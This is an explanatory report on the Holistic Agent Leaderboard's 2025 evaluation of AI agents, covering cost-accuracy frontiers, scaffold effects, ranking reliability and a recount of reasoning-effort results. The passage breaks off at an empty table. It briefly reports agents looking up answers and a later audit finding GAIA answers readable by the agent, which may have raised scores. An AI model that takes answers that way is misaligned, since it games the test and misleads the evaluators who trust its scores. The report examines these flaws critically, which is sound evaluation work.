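# What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found: cost, reasoning effort and agent logs in a large 2025 evaluation of AI agents

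## What HAL ran and how the runs were scored

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton University project that tests AI agents on a common set of tasks and publishes each agent's score and cost. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps to finish a task. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to check the answers. The project's main paper has 31 authors from universities and companies, with Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl as joint first authors and Arvind Narayanan as last author. They posted it in October 2025, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published it in 2026. Philanthropic funders and Princeton pay for the work, though OpenAI and Google have given free credits for running their models.

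HAL grew out of *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), in which Kapoor, Stroebl, Narayanan and two co-authors argued that agent evaluations must control for cost, because otherwise researchers can top a leaderboard just by building extremely costly agents. A year later, costs still rarely appeared next to scores. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) add two complaints in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Results from different groups were hard to compare because each group put different software around its models. Only two of HAL's nine benchmarks had existing results for four or more of HAL's models with the same software. Evaluators also tended to accept scores without reading the record of what the agent did, so an answer the agent had looked up counted the same as one it had worked out.

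### One rollout from start to finish

For example, the study tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 on the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard. Each task gives the agent the code behind a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the code's dependencies, run the code, and answer questions about the results in a file with a prescribed format.

A model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that turn it into an agent. The scaffold in this example is CORE-Agent, a task-specific scaffold that the benchmark's own authors wrote. The HAL team also built a generalist scaffold, which it uses on several benchmarks with little change. This scaffold gives the model web search, a page reader, Python, a command line, a file editor and an image-reading model. The agent makes a new plan every four steps and gets at most 200 steps per task.

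The harness is the software that runs agents on benchmark tasks, records what they do and scores the results. An evaluator starts it with a single command naming the agent, the benchmark and the kind of machine to use. The harness first looks up the model in its price list and stops if it finds no price. For each task, it then rents a separate virtual machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud, installs packages, and copies in the agent's code and the task files. A short wrapper program passes the task to the agent. Evaluators can also run everything on their own computer or in containers, which are lighter than virtual machines but less isolated.

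The agent then works alone. The model reads the instructions, issues a command, gets the output and issues another command. Weave, a logging tool, records every model call and tool call under the task's identifier, along with the number of tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for). When the agent returns an answer, the harness copies the working folder back, deletes the machine and passes the answer to the benchmark's scoring code.

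That single attempt is called a rollout, and its full record is the agent log. A run is one pass of the same agent over all 45 papers, and it produces the two numbers on the leaderboard, accuracy and total cost. Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent got 23 of the 45 papers right (51.1%) for $412.42, or about $9 a paper.

The dollar figure is calculated from token counts and list prices as of 24 September 2025, when Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The reported costs for SWE-Agent, a scaffold for repairing software, are known to be too high because the paper applies the full price to stored input that SWE-Agent reuses at a discount.

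Each benchmark has its own rule for what counts as correct, so accuracy doesn't mean the same thing on all of them. AssistantBench gives partial credit. SciCode divides its 65 problems into 338 smaller ones, but the leaderboard counts only whole problems solved, and no agent solved more than six of the 65.

The evaluator can also set a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks before it answers or acts. For Anthropic's models, "high" in HAL means a budget of 4,096 tokens. OpenAI does not disclose what its low, medium and high settings correspond to. It therefore makes sense to compare one model at two settings, but "high" may mean quite different amounts of thinking for a Claude model and an OpenAI model.

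Separate machines stop rollouts from interfering with one another, but they don't necessarily keep the answers away from the agent. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes a later audit of the generalist scaffold, in which the team found that for one benchmark, GAIA, the task file contained the correct answer and was in a folder the agent could open.

### Benchmarks, models and scale

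Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 30 benchmarks in five domains and chose nine from four of them. They left out cybersecurity because its benchmarks were difficult to integrate with the harness. The last column of the table gives the number of runs used for the paper's main results.

| Benchmark | Domain | What the agent does | Tasks used | Scaffolds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Web | Slow, multi-step web research | 33 | Browser-Use | 12 |
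| GAIA | Web | Questions needing search and reasoning | 165 | Open Deep Research | 12 |
| Online Mind2Web | Web | Actions on live websites | 300 | Browser-Use; SeeAct | 22 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Science | Reproducing published results | 45 | CORE-Agent; generalist | 24 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Science | Data analysis and charts | 102 | SAB Self-Debug | 12 |
| SciCode | Science | Programming scientific algorithms | 65 | SciCode Tool Calling | 12 |
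| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software | Fixing real reported bugs | 50 | SWE-Agent; generalist | 24 |
| USACO | Software | Programming-contest problems | 307 | USACO Episodic + Semantic | 12 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | Changing and booking flights | 50 | Generalist | 12 |

HAL used 33 of AssistantBench's 214 tasks, 165 of GAIA's 450 and 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500. For GAIA and AssistantBench, the team used public questions, while the official leaderboards use private ones, so the mix of tasks may differ. The table lists no task-specific scaffold for TAU-bench because the team discarded that scaffold's results after finding test examples in its prompts.

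The nine models are GPT-5, o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, V3 and R1 from DeepSeek, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. The two Claude models each ran with reasoning off and at high effort, and o4-mini ran at low and high effort. This makes twelve model settings, so most rows of the table show 12 runs, or 24 with two scaffolds.

The exception is Online Mind2Web, where the team used Claude Sonnet 4, again with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, because it estimated that testing Opus 4.1 would cost about $20,000, half the cost of the entire study. Even Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 for one run with Browser-Use. The substitution adds a tenth model to the main results and leaves Opus 4.1 with scores on only eight benchmarks. DeepSeek's two models ran on Online Mind2Web with Browser-Use but not with SeeAct, so the benchmark has 22 runs.

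The study includes 21,730 rollouts, which cost about $40,000 in total, and the logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The average rollout cost roughly $1.80 and used 115,000 tokens. The team encrypts the published logs so that automated scrapers don't collect the tasks and answers.

The headline figure of "21,730 rollouts across nine models" is a loose description, though this doesn't damage the results. Kapoor and colleagues completed 186 runs but report 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark in their main results. The other 44 runs belong to sets they did not finish, such as the generalist scaffold on GAIA. Multiplying the 142 reported runs by the number of tasks in each benchmark gives 17,544 rollouts, about four fifths of the total. The remainder includes models outside the nine, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Online Mind2Web and USACO account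 for well over half of the 17,544, and TAU-bench Airline for 600.

HAL ran most combinations only once because repeating them was too expensive, so most scores come without an estimate of how much they would vary between runs. When an agent had several runs, the leaderboard tables show the best one, which if anything overstates the agent's performance.

### Failures that score as wrong answers

A harness can only test the model that the provider serves. Together AI, a company that hosts openly available models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day of its release and kept the old name. Anyone whose evaluation spanned that day would have mixed two models without knowing it. HAL's own results show signs of this mixing. The detailed tables date R1 to January 2025 on most benchmarks but to May 2025 on AssistantBench and SciCode, while the summary comparing models across benchmarks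 has one row for "DeepSeek R1". On CORE-Bench Hard, with the generalist scaffold, the January version solved one of 45 papers and the May version solved four. The difference is small and could be luck, but it is a reason not to treat the two versions as interchangeable.

Numerical precision can change too. Providers often store a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run, and this can alter its output. OpenRouter, which routes requests to various providers, could by default send one call to a 4-bit copy of a model and the next to an 8-bit copy. Because an agent makes many calls per task, different copies could handle different steps of the same task.

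Rate limits can lower scores more directly, because providers refuse requests that arrive too fast. If the scaffold doesn't retry after a wait or report the error, the agent returns nothing useful and the scoring code marks the task as failed. HAL is more exposed to this than a slower evaluation because it sends requests from hundreds of machines at once, which cuts the running time from weeks to hours. The team modified scaffolds to guard against such failures. It also needed special permission from Anthropic to run larger evaluations, because the default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in the highest tier.

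Some faults are at least easy to notice. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini without support for a setting that many scaffolds relied on, those scaffolds broke and developers had to rewrite them. HAL uses a library called LiteLLM to send the same request to different providers. LiteLLM identified OpenAI's reasoning models by a name pattern that did not match "GPT-5", so evaluators could not set GPT-5's reasoning effort through the library until someone updated it.

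Silent faults are worse, and they can go unnoticed for a long time. The later audit of the generalist scaffold found that it had failed every GAIA task involving an Excel spreadsheet because one software import was missing. Anyone looking only at the scores would have blamed the models. Faults may also explain some of the stranger results in HAL's tables. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, o3 solved 46% of the tasks with SWE-Agent and none with the generalist scaffold, at a cost of $586. o3 may work poorly with that scaffold, or something may have broken. Someone has to read the logs to find out, because accuracy and cost figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

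### Where the leaderboard stands

Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain HAL for two years and to keep adding models. On Princeton University's website for the project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the team writes that it has "paused updating HAL leaderboard with new models" and is working on measuring reliability. The site lists 26,597 rollouts, 4,867 more than the paper, still on nine benchmarks. The newest models among its top entries are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, so the rankings don't show which agents are best in late 2026. Before the pause, in a post on 3 December 2025 that Princeton University reproduces among the team's updates, Kapoor announced that Opus 4.5 had solved CORE-Bench, one of the nine benchmarks.

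Some scores on the site also differ from the paper's for what looks like the same agent. On USACO, o4-mini at low effort scores 30.9% in the paper and 53.1% on the site. Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent scores 54% in the paper and 68% on the site. The cause could be a new run, a repaired scaffold or a change in scoring, so a HAL score is hard to interpret without its date and version.

HAL's budget limited it to single runs, a weakness that later work on reliability addresses. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Roughly, a consistent agent does the same thing each time, a robust one copes with disturbances, a predictable one can tell when it is likely to fail, and a safe one keeps the harm small when it does. They tested 14 models on only two benchmarks,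 GAIA and TAU-bench, but ran each task five times. In *New Paper*, their blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare running a benchmark once to declaring a car safe after one stress test in perfect weather.

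## Comparing agents on cost as well as accuracy

For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues plot agents' accuracy against the cost of the run. They don't merge the two into one score because HAL's data can't determine how many dollars a percentage point of accuracy is worth. Instead, they draw a line called the Pareto frontier along the upper edge of the points. It shows the highest accuracy that an agent, or a random mix of agents, achieves at each level of cost.

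### The frontier on USACO

The programming benchmark USACO is a good example because all twelve model settings ran with the same scaffold. Six are enough to show how the frontier works.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.0% | $1.46 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.1% | $12.08 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0% | $28.10 | No |
| o4-mini High | 58.0% | $44.04 | Yes |
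| GPT-5 | 69.7% | $64.13 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | 51.5% | $267.72 | No |

Opus 4.1 is easy to rule out because GPT-5 solved more problems at about a quarter of the cost. GPT-4.1 is harder to rule out because every agent that scored higher also cost more.

A mix of two other agents does beat GPT-4.1, though. If a coin toss decides whether each problem goes to DeepSeek V3 or o4-mini High, the expected cost and accuracy are halfway between those of the two agents, at $28.06 and about 48.6%. That is 3.6 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 for the same money. On the plot, mixes of two agents lie on the straight line between them, so the frontier is a chain of straight lines (the upper edge of the convex hull).

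The chain starts at zero dollars and zero accuracy, because anyone can choose to run no agent. This starting point keeps Gemini 2.0 Flash off the AssistantBench frontier, even though it was the cheapest agent there. It scored only 2.6%, for $2.18. Running o4-mini Low on about a quarter of the tasks and skipping the rest would cost the same and score about 6.6%.

The frontier is less exact than it looks. On USACO, o4-mini High is on it by only a tenth of a percentage point, because a mix of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5 costing $44.04 would score 57.9%. With 307 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost three points, so a different set of similar problems could easily move o4-mini High off the frontier or GPT-4.1 onto it.

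### Which models reach it

The most expensive model, Opus 4.1, reached the frontier only on CORE-Bench Hard. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven of the nine benchmarks, GPT-5 and o4-mini Low on four each, and DeepSeek R1 on none. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier.

Gemini appeared on the frontier seven times, but it was usually the cheapest agent, and low cost alone is often enough to put an agent there. On ScienceAgentBench it made the frontier with 12.8%, the lowest score of any model using that scaffold. Someone who needs most of the tasks done would have to look at the more accurate, more expensive part of the frontier, where GPT-5 and o4-mini appear more often.

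The leaderboard tables in the same paper suggest two small corrections to these counts. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, o4-mini Low tied for the top score of 54% at the lowest cost, $259, so it belongs on a fifth frontier. The paper also credits Opus 4.1 High with one frontier appearance, apparently on this benchmark, but it cost $1,600 to reach the same 54%, so that appearance probably shouldn't count.

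In Kapoor and colleagues' table, o4-mini Low scored 27.4% on ScienceAgentBench for $3.95, and GPT-5 scored 30.4% for $18.26. They write that o4-mini matched GPT-5's 30% at about a fifth of the cost. The cost ratio is right, but o4-mini solved three fewer of the 102 tasks.

### Dollars and tokens

An agent's dollar cost depends on how many tokens it uses and the price its provider charges for them. When Kapoor and colleagues redraw the frontier using tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 reaches it on three of eight benchmarks rather than one.

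On TAU-bench Airline, Opus 4.1 generated 0.33 million tokens and solved 54% of the tasks, while GPT-5 generated 2.79 million and solved 30%. Opus still cost more, $180 against $53, because Anthropic charged 12 times as much per input token as OpenAI and 7.5 times as much per output token.

At list prices, output accounts for only about $25 of the $180 Opus bill, and input for the rest. An agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so its operator pays for the same text many times. Providers discount this repeated input through caching, but according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, its costs, like those for SWE-Agent, leave out the discount. This probably overstates costs most for agents that take many steps.

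Accuracy rose with token use on six of the nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a sign that better results have mostly come from more computation, with little gain in efficiency. There were large exceptions, such as on AssistantBench, where DeepSeek R1 generated the most tokens of any model (2.57 million) and scored 8.8%, while o3 generated 0.43 million and had the highest score, 38.8%.

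Prices also change after an evaluation. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% after its release. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *USACO Episodic + Semantic* page lists DeepSeek V3 with the same 39.1% as the paper but at $2.78 instead of $12.08, presumably because it uses a lower token price. At the lower price, o4-mini High would no longer be on the frontier, because a $44.04 mix of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5 would score about 59.7%, compared with o4-mini High's 58.0%.

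HAL's website lets visitors enter their own token prices, which is worth doing when choosing an agent. Token counts stay valid for longer than dollar costs, but they can't replace them, because a token from a large model takes more computing power than a token from a small one.

### What the scaffold changes

Kapoor and colleagues' main example of a scaffold effect comes from Online Mind2Web. GPT-5 with SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, scored 42.3% for $171. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, which controls the browser through an automation library, scored 40.0% for $1,577. The second agent cost about nine times as much, though its accuracy was only about two points lower. But the agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

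The comparison is clearer when the model is held fixed. With Sonnet 4, SeeAct scored 36.7% for $246, while Browser-Use scored about three points higher at six times the cost. With GPT-5, Browser-Use scored 32.0% for $736, which was ten points lower than SeeAct and four times as expensive. GPT-5 would have ranked first of ten model settings in an evaluation that used only SeeAct, but seventh of twelve in one that used only Browser-Use.

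According to the paper's summary, Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models do better with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 36.3% with Browser-Use and 30.3% with SeeAct. The OpenAI models that did better with SeeAct were reasoning models, so the difference may not be due to which company made the model.

HAL also compares task-specific scaffolds with its generalist scaffold. In the main text, it does this on two benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini, and concludes that task-specific scaffolds consistently do better. The appendix has enough data to make the same comparison for two more benchmarks.

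| Benchmark | Models run with both | Task-specific scaffold wins | Generalist wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| GAIA | 9 | 3 | 6 |

On GAIA, by contrast, the generalist agent usually scored higher, and by wide margins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet High scored 64.2% with the generalist and 35.8% with Open Deep Research, the scaffold HAL used for GAIA in its main results. The generalist scored lower in three of the nine pairs, two of them by about one point, and was cheaper in eight.

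These GAIA scores may be unreliable because the later audit found two faults in the generalist scaffold. The exposed answers may have raised its scores and the failed Excel tasks may have lowered them, but the accuracy table doesn't show which effect was larger.

The SWE-bench result has a similar problem. SWE-Agent's biggest leads are over generalist runs that barely worked. Besides the o3 run, these include the GPT-4.1 and o4-mini High runs, which each solved one of 50 tasks. With Opus 4.1 the gap was much smaller, with SWE-Agent at 54% and the generalist at 42%. SWE-Agent cost $1,790 and the generalist $478, although the missing caching discount inflates SWE-Agent's figure. The "11 of 12" is therefore a poor measure of the value of specialised design, since some of it may reflect faults in the generalist runs.

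A scaffold can also add cost without adding accuracy. On SciCode, o3 with tools solved six of 65 problems for $111. In another HAL run, o4-mini Low also solved six, for $1.74, with a scaffold that only asks the model for a solution and gives it no tools. The paper's main results leave this scaffold out, so its SciCode frontier overstates the minimum cost of a good score. On TAU-bench Airline, o4-mini High scored 18% for $20.57 with the generalist scaffold, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard front page lists it at 56% for $11.36 with a different one.

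### The CORE-Bench sequel

In late November 2025 the HAL team tested Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. It scored 42.2% with CORE-Agent and 33.3% with the generalist agent, according to HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. Both scores were below the 51.1% that the older Opus 4.1 had reached with CORE-Agent. Then the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team checked the result over three days and confirmed a score of 77.8%.

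Carlini submitted Claude Code runs for three other models too. The table compares them with each model's best score in CORE-Agent.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($332) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% ($100) | 46.7% ($66) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% ($92) | 62.2% ($68) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% ($169) | 77.8% ($87) |

Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent for all four models, but it made Opus 4.1 less accurate. Opus 4.1 scored nine points higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent but 36 points lower with Claude Code.

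Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, offers two possible explanations without choosing between them. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Either would undermine an assumption behind HAL's design, that models and scaffolds are independent enough to compare many models fairly using one scaffold.

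Carlini also found grading errors, and the team traced problems in nine tasks. CORE-Bench accepted answers within a range based on the variation between three runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave exactly the same result, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader accepted only one of the valid readings. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed the ninth task, whose dataset was no longer online.

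This raised the score to 95.5%, or 42 of the remaining 44 tasks, and the HAL team declared the benchmark solved. The gain from 42.2% to 77.8% is a fair comparison of scaffolds because the same automatic grader scored both runs. The 95.5% is not comparable with the other scores on the leaderboard because this is the only agent with a manually corrected result. Kapoor notes that the benchmark is easier than real reproduction work, since it includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and requires reproducing only selected results from each paper.

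### How far the rankings can be trusted

Opus 4.5 raises the question of whether a leaderboard ranks models at all, or only particular pairings of models and scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested this on 29,923 HAL rollouts. They used generalizability theory, a statistical method for separating lasting differences between test-takers from the effects of the test conditions. Its basic measure is a coefficient between 0 and 1:

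**reliability = signal / (signal + noise)**

Signal is the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Noise is the variance that could change their order if someone repeated the evaluation under slightly different conditions. If the signal is three times as large as the noise, reliability is 0.75.

The reliability of a ranking depends on its purpose. A company choosing an agent to deploy is comparing fixed pairs of model and scaffold, so how well a model fits its scaffold is part of the signal. Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for such pairs across the nine benchmarks. A researcher who wants to know which model is better has to count that fit as noise, because it might disappear with another scaffold. Reliability then falls to between 0.148 and 0.841.

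Adding tasks does little to close this gap. It averages out the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains, but every new task still runs through the same few scaffolds. With an unlimited number of tasks, the formula for ranking models becomes:

**reliability = M / (M + F/k)**

Here M is the variance between models, F is the variance due to how well particular models fit particular scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. Only adding scaffolds can shrink the F/k term, and Hardy and colleagues had two or three per benchmark. They estimate that an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, where GPT-5 moved from seventh place to first, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

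Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models. Agreement is lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852. The high figure for CORE-Bench Hard is consistent with the Opus 4.5 result because it covers 34 model settings of very different strength, and most of them can keep their rough order while a few at the top change places.

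These estimates are imprecise because there are so few scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The estimates also depend on which models are compared, because models of similar strength are harder to rank on any benchmark. High reliability across a whole leaderboard also doesn't establish which of two neighbouring models is better. When Hardy and colleagues pooled all nine benchmarks, the probability that one model was really better than the next was often close to 50%.

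To rank models across different kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the budget over several benchmarks, which they project would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 for the same number of tasks. HAL's results suggest that one benchmark is a poor guide to another, as the average rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.46, and between AssistantBench and CORE-Bench Hard it is only 0.07. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running all nine benchmarks costs more than $47,000, but they project that a balanced selection of tasks would give similar reliability for about $19,000.

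## Testing whether more reasoning effort raises accuracy

An evaluator can change a model's reasoning effort, or how much it thinks, and keep everything else the same. This makes its effect easier to isolate than that of swapping scaffolds, which changes an agent's prompts, tools and control code together. HAL's main results include 36 pairs of runs with the same model, scaffold and benchmark, one at a lower effort setting and one at "high".

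Twelve of the pairs compare o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort. The other 24 compare Claude models with reasoning off and with reasoning set to "high". Of these, twelve use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten use Opus 4.1 and two use Sonnet 4.

### What the 36 pairs show

In their abstract, Kapoor and colleagues list "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" among their surprising findings. In the body of the paper, they make the weaker claim that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of the 36 pairs, a count that includes ties. A recount from the score tables in the paper's appendix gives the following results (changes are in percentage points).

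| Model | Pairs | Lower at high effort | Equal | Higher | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | +4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| All | 36 | 17 | 4 | 15 | +0.4 |

Accuracy fell at higher reasoning effort in 17 of 36 pairs of runs, or 47%, so the abstract's claim that it fell in a majority is wrong as worded. The body's figure of 21 pairs without improvement is correct, but 17 falls against 15 rises is about what one would expect if effort made no difference. The average change was slightly positive, with o4-mini gaining about four points and the Claude models together losing 1.4.

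Most of the falls in accuracy were also small. Eleven of the 17 were differences of two tasks or fewer, compared with four of the 15 rises. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, Opus 4.1 went from solving 28 tasks to solving 27.

Accuracy changed a lot for a few pairs. The largest fall was Opus 4.1 on TAU-bench Airline, from 54% to 32%, and the largest rise was o4-mini on USACO, from 30.9% to 58.0%. The USACO pair raises the average considerably; without it, the mean change over the other 35 pairs would be −0.3 points.

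The appendix has ten more pairs that the paper leaves out of this comparison, mostly because the team did not finish the set of runs they belong to. This count excludes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose lower setting the tables don't specify. Accuracy rose in six of the ten pairs, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The largest rise, from 30.3% to 64.8% on GAIA for Claude Opus 4 with the generalist scaffold, is also the largest change anywhere in the paper. A jump that large looks more like the result of a fault in the weaker run than an effect of more reasoning, but either way the extra pairs don't support the idea that more reasoning effort usually lowers accuracy.

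### What the setting changed

The Claude and o4-mini pairs test different changes. For Claude, HAL compared no explicit reasoning with a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens. o4-mini reasons at both of its settings, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the reasoning budget for either.

The reasoning-effort setting limits or encourages thinking in each model call. It doesn't fix how many calls the agent makes, so a model that thinks more at each step can still produce less text overall if it finishes or gives up sooner. Kapoor and colleagues report completion tokens, meaning all the text the model generated, for most runs, and the table shows a selection.

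| Model and benchmark | Completion tokens, lower → high (millions) | Accuracy, lower → high |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, CORE-Bench Hard (generalist) | 0.70 → 5.27 | 15.6% → 35.6% |
| o4-mini, GAIA | 1.94 → 15.61 | 47.9% → 55.8% |
| o4-mini, SciCode | 2.77 → 8.47 | 4.6% → 4.6% |
| o4-mini, SWE-bench Mini (SWE-Agent) | 7.27 → 6.34 | 54% → 50% |
| Opus 4.1, SWE-bench Mini (SWE-Agent) | 0.73 → 0.74 | 54% → 54% |
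| Opus 4.1, USACO | 1.22 → 1.19 | 48.2% → 51.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AssistantBench | 0.55 → 0.16 | 16.7% → 13.1% |

With higher reasoning effort, o4-mini's output at least tripled in ten of the twelve pairs, and accuracy rose in six of those ten. In the other two pairs, output and accuracy both fell slightly.

In six of Opus 4.1's ten pairs, total output changed by less than about a fifth, so the "high" runs in those pairs contained hardly more text than the runs without reasoning. HAL therefore tested a large increase in thinking for o4-mini but often a very small one for Opus. This may be why o4-mini gained more, and it makes the Claude results weak evidence about the effect of a very large thinking budget.

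Costs followed a similar pattern, with the high-effort run having the lower listed cost in 14 of the 36 pairs. On GAIA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated more than twice as much text at high effort (3.34 million tokens against 1.51 million), but the run cost $114 instead of $415. Since per-token prices were the same, the high-effort run must have used far less input text, probably because the agent took fewer steps.

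The reported token counts and costs may be too high. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that HAL's logging tool often recorded one model call at two levels and that the harness added both. In just over half of the runs Liu checked for this error, the reported tokens were exactly twice the true number. The doubling depends on the scaffold and the model's provider, so both runs in a pair will often, but not necessarily, have the same error. Double counting alone can't explain differences much larger than twofold, such as those for o4-mini on CORE-Bench Hard and Sonnet on AssistantBench.

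### How large a difference has to be

Most settings had only one run, so a difference between two of them may just be luck. A standard error measures how far a score would typically move if someone drew a new set of similar tasks and ran the agent again. For an agent that solves a share p of n tasks, it is:

**standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)**

With 50 tasks and 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score is √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. The variances of two independent scores add, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points. Two scores on a 50-task benchmark would have to differ by around 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

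By this standard, only three of the 36 differences are larger than two standard errors. They are o4-mini's gains on USACO (27 points) and on CORE-Bench Hard with the generalist scaffold (20 points), and Opus 4.1's 22-point fall on TAU-bench. But about two of 36 comparisons should pass this threshold by chance even if effort had no effect. Only the USACO gain, at seven standard errors, is clearly too large to be due to chance.

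This calculation treats the two runs as independent, although both attempted the same tasks. A difficult task is likely to defeat the agent at either setting, and tasks on which both runs agree add nothing to the difference. If b is the number of tasks that only the lower-effort run solved, and c the number that only the high-effort run solved, then:

**standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

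On TAU-bench, Opus 4.1 solved 27 of 50 tasks without reasoning and 16 at high effort, a fall of 22 percentage points. If all 16 were among the 27, then 11 tasks were solved only without reasoning and none only at high effort. The standard error of the difference is then about 6 points, and the fall is convincing. If the two runs had no solved tasks in common, the standard error is about 13 points, and the fall could easily be chance. The actual overlap is probably closer to the first case, but the score tables give only totals. The task-by-task results in HAL's published logs would settle the question.

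Small standard errors would still not rule out a fault in the scaffold or the grader. Such faults have since come to light in the evaluations that produced two of the three large differences.

### Revised scores on USACO

The largest effect in the study, o4-mini's gain from higher reasoning effort on USACO, has shrunk from 27 points to about 12, which is still roughly three standard errors. An older copy of HAL's *USACO* page has the paper's scores of 30.9% at low effort and 58.0% at high effort, from one run each. On the current home page, Kapoor and colleagues list 53.1% and 64.8%.

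The home page gives no reason for the change. GPT-5's score also moved, but only from 69.7% to 69.1%, while its listed cost rose from $64 to $117, which suggests that the team ran the benchmark again. Chance can't plausibly explain o4-mini's new low-effort score, because a rise of 22 points on 307 problems is more than five standard errors. Something about the set-up must have changed, and most likely a fault lowered the score in the original low-effort run. If so, more than half of the largest effect in the study came from that fault rather than from reasoning effort.

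With the new scores, o4-mini's average gain over its twelve pairs drops from 4.1 points to just under 3, and the average over all 36 pairs becomes almost exactly zero. The revised SWE-Agent score for Opus 4.1 without reasoning (68%) may also no longer equal the high-effort run's score.

### A grading fault on TAU-bench

Accuracy fell at high reasoning effort in all three TAU-bench pairs, including the two largest falls in the study. All three pairs used the generalist scaffold, and Liu found that the benchmark had graded only about half of that scaffold's attempts.

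In TAU-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The benchmark checks the result only after the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The generalist scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, so the harness recorded a failure without checking the database.

Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and applied the benchmark's grading rule to the ungraded attempts. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the generalist agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. The HAL team reproduced the problem in October 2026 and now describes these scores as a lower bound.

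Liu's corrected figures combine the effort settings for each model, so they don't show how much of the fall in Opus 4.1's score would remain after the correction. The fault could easily have affected one setting more than the other. For example, if Opus ended more conversations with an unanswered message when it reasoned, its score would drop even if it handled the bookings equally well.

HAL also ran these models with Tool Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, and the benchmark graded 98% of that scaffold's attempts. Scores on HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page show the opposite pattern.

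| Model | Generalist, lower → high | Tool Calling, lower → high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% → 32% | 50% → 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% → 44% | 44% → 52% |
| o4-mini | 22% → 18% | 36% → 56% |

Each of these results still comes from a single run on 50 tasks, so the two-point gain for Opus means it solved one more task. But the results offer little evidence that reasoning makes agents worse at customer service.

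The next table shows how the overall count depends on these corrections. All the figures are recalculated from HAL's published scores.

| Scores used | Lower | Equal | Higher | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
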